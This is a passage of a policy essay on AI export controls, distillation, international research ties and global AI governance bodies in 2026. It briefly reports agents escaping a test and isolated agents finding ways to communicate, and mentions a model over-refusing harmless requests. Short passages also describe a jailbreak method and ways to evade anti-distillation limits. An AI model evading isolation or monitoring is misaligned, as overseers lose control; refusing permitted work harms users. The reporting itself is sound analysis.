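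The government feared that users could jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, in which a user asks the model to read a program and fix its flaws. According to the company, this revealed a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Even so, cutting off foreigners would have been an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could use the same method.

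The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that users had access again on 1 July.

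Anthropic promised at the time to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong reason to avoid an open conflict with the government. The promises are sensible, but the government obtained them by shutting down a product first and negotiating afterwards. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised this as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

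Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a law with a transparent and fair procedure. The United States has since moved further from a general rule. The AI Diffusion Rule would have used published criteria to control the export of some model weights, but BIS formally removed that control in November. Officials can still try to restrict a single model by letter, as they did in June, so companies and their foreign customers have no published threshold to plan around.

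### Keeping the hacking skills for selected users

Anthropic had already found a more precise way to limit access. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of software weaknesses. It offered the model only to selected companies and public bodies through its Project Glasswing programme. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the programme had grown to about 200 organisations by June. These organisations could repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool. Everyone else got Fable 5, which refuses many requests about hacking. Some users complained that it also refused harmless requests.

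This approach restricts the dangerous skill and leaves the rest of the model available. A hospital in Lyon can use Fable 5 to summarise patient records but not to attack a network. The developer can check the few hundred organisations that need the stronger version, which it couldn't do for hundreds of millions of customers.

If a company or a government selects mostly American organisations, though, foreign power stations and banks remain exposed for longer. In early June Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US order cut them off. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, adds that the administration also temporarily kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly. Allied governments can't plan their cyber defences around a model they could suddenly lose access to.

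### Copying through the front door

Controls on chips and weights do little against distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy doesn't learn everything, but it can pick up skills such as programming far more cheaply than by discovering them through its own training. If a company charged $25 for a million word fragments, ten billion fragments of answers would cost $250,000, compared with a projected $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026.

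US officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Beijing rejects the accusation and says the United States wants a monopoly on AI, according to Business Standard. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle, since two models may give similar answers because one learned from the other or because both learned from the same AI-written texts on the internet. The companies have better evidence in their customer records, but they benefit from blaming China for strong competition.

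A developer can make distillation harder by blocking accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, limiting how much each customer can ask and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Customers who want to copy the model can respond by spreading their questions over many accounts or buying access through a reseller. A government can help developers by letting competing companies share information about suspicious accounts and by penalising resellers. It can't stop distillation completely without closing the models to ordinary customers, because those copying a model buy the same answers as everyone else.

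If distillation explains much of China's progress, chip controls have less effect on the gap than their supporters hope, and protecting the models better would widen the gap. A Chinese company that distils relies on the leader's models, so it may fall further behind once the leader stops selling its best one.

### Pax Silica

The United States also uses access to its technology to hold a coalition together. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK were among the first to sign its declaration, a political statement without the force of a treaty. Kazakhstan, which has important minerals and cheap electricity, joined in June 2026. Members can hope for investment, factories and a place in American supply chains.

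Three weeks after joining Pax Silica, Kazakhstan also became one of 29 founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. According to Business Standard, the US State Department says a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision of AI. The word "substantively" leaves Washington room to tolerate a member that signs a Chinese declaration but does little else.

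Membership of Pax Silica doesn't guarantee chips. Singapore was an early partner, and BIS still put it on a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. A government has less reason to turn down a Chinese offer if loyalty to the United States doesn't exempt it from American licences.

### Do the controls make AI safer?

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect America's lead. A lead can make AI safer if the leader uses part of it to take precautions. In 2026 the gap was three to eight months, so American laboratories could have slowed down together for much longer than OpenAI's two-week halt in August without China overtaking them. But they paused only after accidents, and one at a time. The controls may have given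 the United States time, but it had no plan for using it, and neither Moolenaar nor BIS mentioned safety work when they announced the rule.

Supporters also see the controls as leverage, because Washington could offer to lift them in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. This works only if China wants what it is offered. In 2026 Beijing refused most of the H200s, which are two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Washington had made a concession by allowing their sale, without any publicly known promise on AI safety in return. Blackwell and Rubin chips may be worth more in a negotiation, since Washington has never approved them for China.

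Huang argued that the controls hurt the United States itself. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, also said in January that licensed sales would strengthen American technology. The year's events count against this argument, at least for now. Beijing pushed its companies towards domestic chips even while Washington was allowing sales, so selling the H200 didn't keep China dependent. Nvidia also barely needed the Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule could cut $44–62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year, but that the company expects no loss because other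 buyers are waiting for every chip. The argument would become stronger if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese chips became good enough to sell widely abroad.

It is harder to judge whether the controls have made the two countries more hostile. Greater hostility would reduce any safety gained from a larger lead. In October China proposed its own controls on AI exports, and after the November rule its commerce ministry promised countermeasures but didn't name any. The two governments were therefore restricting each other by late 2026, but chips are only one cause of the tension, along with Taiwan and trade.

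The damage to relations with allies is easier to see. The June order stopped organisations in friendly countries from using a tool that Washington had just allowed them to use, over a problem they hadn't caused. It gave those governments a good reason to keep an open model in reserve, even a Chinese one. Chip controls do less of this harm as long as allies can still buy chips. The United States could limit the damage by publishing the capability level at which it would restrict a model, giving allies notice except in an emergency, and letting vetted foreign hospitals, banks and power companies keep their access.

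## How can AI research stay international?

Researchers in rival countries can still read each other's papers and often work together, but moving abroad and meeting in person have become harder. American and Chinese scientists write a shrinking share of their AI papers together, far fewer specialists are moving to the United States, and the leading companies disclose less about their best models. Governments have good reason to block some exchanges, such as projects that a foreign spy agency secretly pays for. Governments do the least damage when they name the organisation or the kind of result that worries them and allow all other exchanges.

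### What crosses borders, and what governments restrict

| Form of exchange | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Published papers | few, since American export law exempts most published research |
| Joint projects | rules on foreign partners and funding |
| Study and work abroad | visa bans, fees and delays |
| Conferences | visas and financial sanctions |
| Shared code and models | licences, and China's draft controls on its largest models |
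| Chips and closed models | export controls, and companies' own country bans |

These forms of exchange depend on one another. A doctoral student who moves from Beijing to Pittsburgh often keeps writing papers with former classmates, so a visa refusal can prevent joint papers that no rule forbids. Publishing work freely doesn't guarantee that anyone abroad reads it. Across disciplines, Chinese researchers cite American research far more than Americans cite Chinese research, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026).

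### Are Americans and Chinese still writing papers together?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that international cooperation was highest from 2017 to 2021. Since 2022, they found, the network has been splitting into an American and a Chinese group. Joint work between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links the falling share of international papers in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less cooperation between China and the United States.

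The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall even as the number of joint papers rises. Suppose Chinese researchers publish 100 papers, 30 with foreign co-authors, and some years later publish 200, 40 with foreign co-authors. The number of joint papers has risen by a third, but their share has dropped from 30% to 20%. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) attributes much of the decline in China's share to this kind of growth at home. Between 2018 and 2022, the share fell in all 20 fields with enough data. It fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering, 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. If security rules for sensitive fields were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology.

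That is a good argument against blaming field-specific rules, but it doesn't rule out politics in general as a cause. Visa delays and fear of investigation affected psychologists as well as engineers. The pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, also affected both.

Other counts suggest that cooperation has stalled rather than collapsed. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) reports that the yearly number of collaborations among the United States, the EU and China has stayed level. In data up to 2024, China was still the most important foreign partner in AI research for the United States, the UK and the EU, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

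If the two groups separate, China will start with fewer partners. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) treats two countries as linked if their researchers write papers together. In 2017–2021 the United States had significant links with 46 countries and China with 17, mainly neighbours and allies. But the United States will benefit less from its wider network if Americans miss what Chinese laboratories discover. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had changed some of the industry's practices.

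### Where researchers come from and where they work

Most studies of AI talent sample authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The figures below for 2019 and 2022 come mostly from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, as reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Those for 2025 come from The Economist, some via City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

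| Researchers with papers at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their careers in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% | – |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | – |
| Chinese with a foreign graduate degree who had gone home | 12% | – | 28% |

Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether Chinese researchers already in the United States were leaving. The 2019 sample included 100 people who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

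The 28% in the table is consistent with this because it comes from a new sample in 2025, which includes younger people and those who studied outside the United States. Established researchers have mostly stayed, and recent graduates seem more willing to return. Even a few returners can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

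Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Together, these figures imply that the inflow fell from about 55% of its 2017 level to 11% in one year. A drop that sudden might partly reflect delays in recording recent moves. Fortune (2026) adds that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

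American policy has made moving to the United States less attractive. A presidential order in May 2020 denied entry to graduate students from Chinese universities with suspected military ties. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new skilled-worker (H-1B) visa applications for people abroad. Prosecutors also charged several Chinese-born scientists with hiding ties to China, but many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

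Some people trained in the United States do go on to build up China's AI industry, as defenders of these limits fear, but by Sheehan and Zhuang's figures the United States kept almost nine researchers for each one who went to China. Stricter visa rules would not have held DeepSeek back much either. The Hoover Institution examined the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never worked or studied outside China.

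Other governments are using the opportunity to recruit foreign researchers. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025 that requires no invitation from an employer, and the EU set aside €500 million for 2025–27 to attract researchers. The cheapest remedy for the United States would be to decide visa applications quickly and issue visas that last for a whole degree, with closer checks on the few applicants who have military ties.

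### What companies keep to themselves

Nobody can count the papers that companies decide not to publish, but indirect measures all suggest that secrecy is increasing. Developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to AlgeriaTech, which cites Stanford's figures. Analytics Drift reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of that fall came from adding new questions and companies to the index. Researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

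Private companies make over 90% of notable models, so their secrecy probably keeps more frontier work from foreign scientists than any research-security law does. It also keeps that work from most American scientists. Governments can't easily force a company to publish its methods, but they can require publication when they pay for the research.

### The NeurIPS boycott

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that excluded papers from institutions under US sanctions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned and that the China Computer Federation had called for people to stay away from the conference unless the rule changed. The handbook linked to a US government database that combines several lists with different effects. The government freezes the assets of companies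 listed as Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and bars Americans from almost all dealings with them. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on another list, which only stops Americans from trading in their shares and bonds. That restriction doesn't apply to reviewing papers, but the handbook treated both lists alike.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientists, accused NeurIPS's organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). CAST also stopped paying for Chinese scientists to attend. Four days after publishing the handbook, NeurIPS corrected the rule, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only SDNs and people who represent or are affiliated with them.

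CAST still refuses to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. A Chinese researcher who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear of harming their careers. The American organisers' mistake started the dispute, but CAST, a Chinese body, kept punishing Chinese scientists for taking part after the organisers had corrected it.

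NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its conference for Sydney in December, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris. This helps people who can't get an American visa, but the foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California and has to obey US sanctions wherever it meets. The US Treasury could solve this legal problem by allowing peer review and publication for everyone. It set a partial precedent in 2004, when it told IEEE, a society of engineers, that IEEE could review and edit papers from countries under embargo without a licence.

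### When suspicion is justified

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 says the institute funds research that helps China's Ministry of State Security spy, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, including some on AI and cybersecurity, and MI5 believes that many of them didn't know who was paying. China's embassy called the allegations fabricated, according to Hindustan Times' *UK spy agency MI5 accuses Chinese institution of espionage*. Outsiders can do little to check either account.

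The warning has legal consequences. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit an offence by helping a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to have known they were doing so. Now that the link is public, few will be able to say they didn't know. Outlook India's *MI5 Warns UK Academics Over China Research Institute Linked To Espionage* reports that MI5 has advised anyone still working on such a project to get independent legal advice.

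A warning like this is much better than vague advice to be careful with China. A professor in Leeds who knows which funder to avoid can go on working with other Chinese colleagues. But MI5 also wants researchers to find out where a Chinese partner's money ultimately comes from, which a professor can hardly do alone. The British government has a team that advises universities on such questions. If its answers take months, cautious universities will drop their Chinese partners. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that everyone tends to overreact to be safe.

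### Which safety results can rivals share?

The United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Excluding a whole field is simple, but it also rules out work that would make both countries safer.

In 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that governments ask whether a joint project could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They considered verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable subjects for joint projects. The table applies similar questions to five kinds of result.

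| Result | What a rival gains in safety | What a rival gains in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how agents escaped from a test | can repair the same fault | very little |
| Way to check what a data centre is doing | can prove that it keeps an agreement | little, but may learn weak points in the chips |
| Test of hacking skill | can measure the danger | practice tasks for training a better hacker |
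| Method for making models follow instructions | fewer harmful answers | a more useful product |
| Cheaper way to train | none directly | a stronger model from the same chips |

The distinction works well for the first entries in the table. When METR published its account of the attack on Hugging Face, developers everywhere could learn that supposedly isolated agents might find a way to communicate. Knowing this doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

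Safety research is very hard to separate from commercially valuable research in the case of instruction-following. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences partly as safety research, to make systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. The method also helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. Anyone who had promised to share all safety research would have had to share this method too.

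Governments should therefore decide what can be shared by the type of result, not by whether researchers call it safety research. Incident reports and testing standards can be open by default. For a test of a model's hacking skill, developers can publish the scores and how they ran the test but keep the tasks private. Security researchers already do something similar when they tell a company about a flaw and publish the details only after the company has had time to fix it.

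Cooperation in research on AI governance has survived better than official relations. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that this research intensified even as policy cooperation broke down. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) is a European example. The report was led from Beijing and Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several European universities, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It criticises export controls and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations, both Chinese positions. Joint research like this can build trust and a common vocabulary, but it can't replace technical work that the leading developers would use.

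### A new institute or an open programme?

In March 2021 a commission advising the US government recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, written by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University in 2022, sets out a detailed plan. An American university would host the institute, which would have its own laboratory and run fellowships and workshops. The National Science Foundation would lead for the United States, and "like-minded" governments would share the cost and negotiate a founding agreement on research, security and values.

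The case for international cooperation is that it lets countries share costs and produces better science. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of ten large research producers, counting the EU as one, which found that papers with authors from several countries were more often among the most cited, especially papers from four or more countries. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* makes a similar case for the two leading countries. But successful scientists find foreign partners more easily, so part of the difference would probably exist without any cooperation.

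The institute was still only a proposal in late 2026, and it would do little about the present split because it would bring together allies who already cooperate and leave out China. Researchers from member countries would also need American visas, which looks like a bigger drawback now than it did in 2022. Zhang and colleagues allow for satellite centres, and today it would make sense to put the main laboratory outside the United States.

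The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021–27, though only a small part of that is for AI. Countries outside the EU can pay to join, which lets their scientists compete for grants as scientists in member states do. Britain, Canada and South Korea have joined this way. Britain expected to pay about €2.6 billion a year for Horizon Europe and the EU's Earth-observation programme together. Researchers in most poorer countries can receive money without their governments paying anything. The EU has limited Chinese participation, beginning with projects that are close to commercial use.

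European countries are also well placed to keep contact with China. Only American scientists write more papers with Chinese colleagues than British scientists do, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. A European university could host joint work on incident reports or testing standards, which an American university would now hesitate to do.

### Letting outsiders study closed models

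Anyone can download and examine the best Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. Scientists in China therefore have no official way even to send prompts to the systems that many safety papers discuss. Researchers in countries friendly to the United States have access, but they can lose it overnight, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

Users who test a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use, and the company can then close their accounts. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report what they find. Such a promise protects researchers only as long as the company keeps it. A law would protect them more reliably, but it would have to define good faith to prevent criminals from using the law by claiming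 to be researchers.

Researchers in other countries can study a model's internals while the developer keeps the weights. A scientist in Nairobi, for example, can send a program to the developer, which runs it on its own machines. A reviewer checks that the results don't reveal the weights before sending them back. This is slow and takes up the developer's staff time. A government could pay for it, and could have an independent reviewer decide which experiments to refuse, so that a company can't turn down work just because it might be embarrassing.

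### Computing power for poorer countries

Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2024 with its two federal institutes of technology and partners including Data Science Africa. The network is meant to open supercomputers such as Alps to researchers who have nothing similar at home. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, which has trained scientists from developing countries since 1964, backs a consortium with a similar purpose. Sharing existing machines is cheap and quick because nobody has to build a data centre first, but visiting researchers have to wait if the owners need the machines themselves.

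The sums are small. British researchers can get a starter award of up to 10,000 chip-hours, worth about $20,000 at $2 an hour. A tenth of Alps's capacity would supply 940 awards of that size a year. Giving one to 100 teams in each of 50 countries would cost about $100 million a year, roughly what Amazon plans to spend on capital investment every four hours in 2026.

Development banks could pay for some of this. The Asian Development Bank financed the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, who want funders to renew support only after regular reports on results. Loans are better suited to data centres with paying customers. Research rarely earns enough to repay a loan, so university teams would need grants.

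Cheap computing time alone won't keep researchers at home. India subsidises tens of thousands of chips, yet in 2025 it had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in Stanford's data, more than twice Canada's, according to ThePrint. A programme that also paid salaries and hired engineers to help new users would reach fewer teams with the same money, but would give them more reason to stay.

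## What can international organisations do with the powers they have?

International organisations can pool evidence about AI, write voluntary standards and train people in poorer countries. None of them can make a developer hand over a model for inspection or stop a training run. Several bodies already pool evidence and write standards, so another would add little. It would help more to give an existing body a narrow task that governments can't do well alone, such as passing on reports of accidents.

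### Who belongs, who pays and what is binding

The table includes the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies), the G7 group of large economies, the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), and two UN bodies. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2026.

| Body | Members | Task | Who pays | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
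| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | yearly report on the evidence | UN and voluntary donors | none |
| UN Global Dialogue | all UN members | yearly meeting | UN and voluntary donors | none |
| OECD | mostly rich democracies | principles, data and definitions | member states | voluntary |
| G7 Hiroshima process | seven countries and the EU | code of conduct for developers | the country in the chair | voluntary |
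| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states, and others that join | protecting rights and democracy | member states | binding once ratified |
| Network of AI safety institutes | nine countries and the EU at its launch | common ways to test models | each government, for its own institute | none |
| AI summits | whomever the host invites | declarations and company promises | the host | none |
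| WAICO | 38 founding members | training, technology and standards | not announced | treaty setting up the organisation |

The national institutes have the most practical expertise. Britain gives its institute about £66 million a year, which pays for staff who test frontier models. The G7 has no permanent staff, and what each summit does about AI depends on how much its host cares about the subject.

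### What they have changed so far

The summits have had the clearest effect on developers. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Meta and Amazon published theirs shortly before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But nobody could enforce these promises, and when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the summit process provided no way to object.

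The declarations have also required little of governments. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of possible catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries signed, including the United States and China, but the measures were all voluntary. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such texts regularly pair the great opportunities of AI with its serious risks. This makes them easy to sign, because a government can stress whichever it prefers.

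The OECD's best-known contribution is its definition of an "AI system", which it revised in 2023. The EU adopted most of the revised definition in the AI Act, where it helps determine which products the law covers. The G7 published a code of conduct in October 2023, and the OECD turned it into a questionnaire. By 2025, 20 organisations had published their answers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Outsiders can now compare how these organisations say they manage risk, but nobody checks the answers.

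Testing by safety institutes can lead directly to changes in a product. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. But the institute did this under its own agreement with OpenAI, not through the network. The network mainly helps its members compare their methods, for instance by running the same test in several languages.

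The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the only agreement in the table that sets binding rules for AI. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt national-security work and choose how to apply it to private companies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) formed part of its plan for the EU to join. The EU intends to carry out the convention through its existing AI Act, so joining would change little there. The convention could matter more in a country without such a law.

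### What the UN delivered in 2026

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel collects evidence, and the Dialogue lets governments discuss it. Both cover only civilian AI, so they can't address the military side of the competition between the United States and China. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

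The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. Its main warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports that, according to the panel, the complexity of the tasks that models can do has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, it will grow almost sixfold between July and the panel's next report, due in May 2027.

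The panel's own figures are an example of the delay. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the American and Chinese shares of computing power that the panel gave. These apparently come from Epoch AI's count for May 2025, so they were over a year old when the panel published them. The panel also found, more usefully for policy, that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These countries could share one team of testers more easily than each could recruit its own.

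The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). By December, neither the Dialogue nor the panel had led to a known change in what any government or developer did. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can't review the bodies' mandates until 2027 or 2028. A country can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, but such resolutions aren't binding.

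The Security Council has more power because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. It used this power on dangerous technology in 2004, when it ordered all states, in Resolution 1540, to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Council on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press, but a briefing creates no obligations.

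The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and both voted for that resolution because it was aimed at other people. They might accept a similar duty to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, but neither is likely to let the Council limit companies in its own country. Oweke considers it extremely hard to convince the US government that the UN should do more than host frank discussions.

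### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By early August it had 37 members, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows technical standards in China. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU country.

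SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. Ordinary population figures put the share at about 40%, with more than two fifths of those people in China. China is also the only country on the August list that builds models close to the frontier.

WAICO's stated aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its three priorities, according to SESEC, are to train people and spread technology to developing countries, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and support the UN's work. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also mentions common technical standards and support for open-source software in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

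The matching service could be valuable to both sides. If Senegal wanted an AI system for its tax office, WAICO could help it find a supplier and train the staff. Because China is the only member with leading models, the supplier would probably be Chinese, and so would many of the technical standards. SESEC leaves open whether members will get a real choice or just adopt what China offers.

China's announcements about WAICO give neither a budget nor a voting rule. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, but SESEC reported in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The voting rule will strongly affect how much control China has. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend mainly on how much capital a member provides. China holds over a quarter of the votes, enough to block major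 decisions, which need three quarters. If WAICO instead gave each country one vote, its African members could easily outvote China, but they would still depend on it for technology and probably for money.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman noted that China was the first country to ratify it, and put the number of founding members at 38. China was then still setting up the organisation, so it is too early to judge it by its record.

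President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the Shanghai conference and said a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI for everyone. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese policy commentary, contrasts an open Chinese approach with American export controls. That contrast became less convincing in October, when Beijing proposed licences for exports of its own largest models. Under the draft, WAICO members would have no guaranteed right to the best Chinese systems.

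The United States objects that WAICO promotes a competing vision of AI, which is why it warned members of Pax Silica. The concern has some basis, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems will find it harder to switch later. But staying out of WAICO doesn't prevent this. Business Standard reports that China has given official grants and loans for projects using AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the main recipients, and none was on the August list of WAICO members. If Washington wants these countries to choose American technology, it will have to offer them training and affordable services as well.

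### Which jobs nobody does

Researchers have proposed many more organisations than governments have created. Natorski cites Maas and Villalobos's survey of 47 proposals, which sorts the organisations' functions into seven groups. Five functions are enough to show where the gaps are.

| Function | Who does it now | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling evidence | UN panel, International AI Safety Report, OECD, national institutes | duplicated |
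| Setting standards | OECD, G7, Council of Europe, technical standards bodies, soon WAICO | duplicated, mostly voluntary |
| Spreading capacity | UN agencies, development banks, national programmes, soon WAICO | begun, with little money |
| Inspecting | national institutes, usually with the developer's consent | no international body |
| Enforcing | national governments, and the EU in its own market | no international body |

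The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, both pool evidence and draw on much of the same research. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, only five months before the panel's report. The two could reasonably share one evidence base, with the panel writing the version for all UN members, since it can reach governments that took no part in the summits.

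Duplicate standards are more of a nuisance, because a company may have to satisfy several of them. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the UN panel counted more than 40 sets of rules and ethical guidelines and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work. A new body could do more good by testing the existing ones. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, so it could run the same model through the tests each recommends and publish how the results differ.

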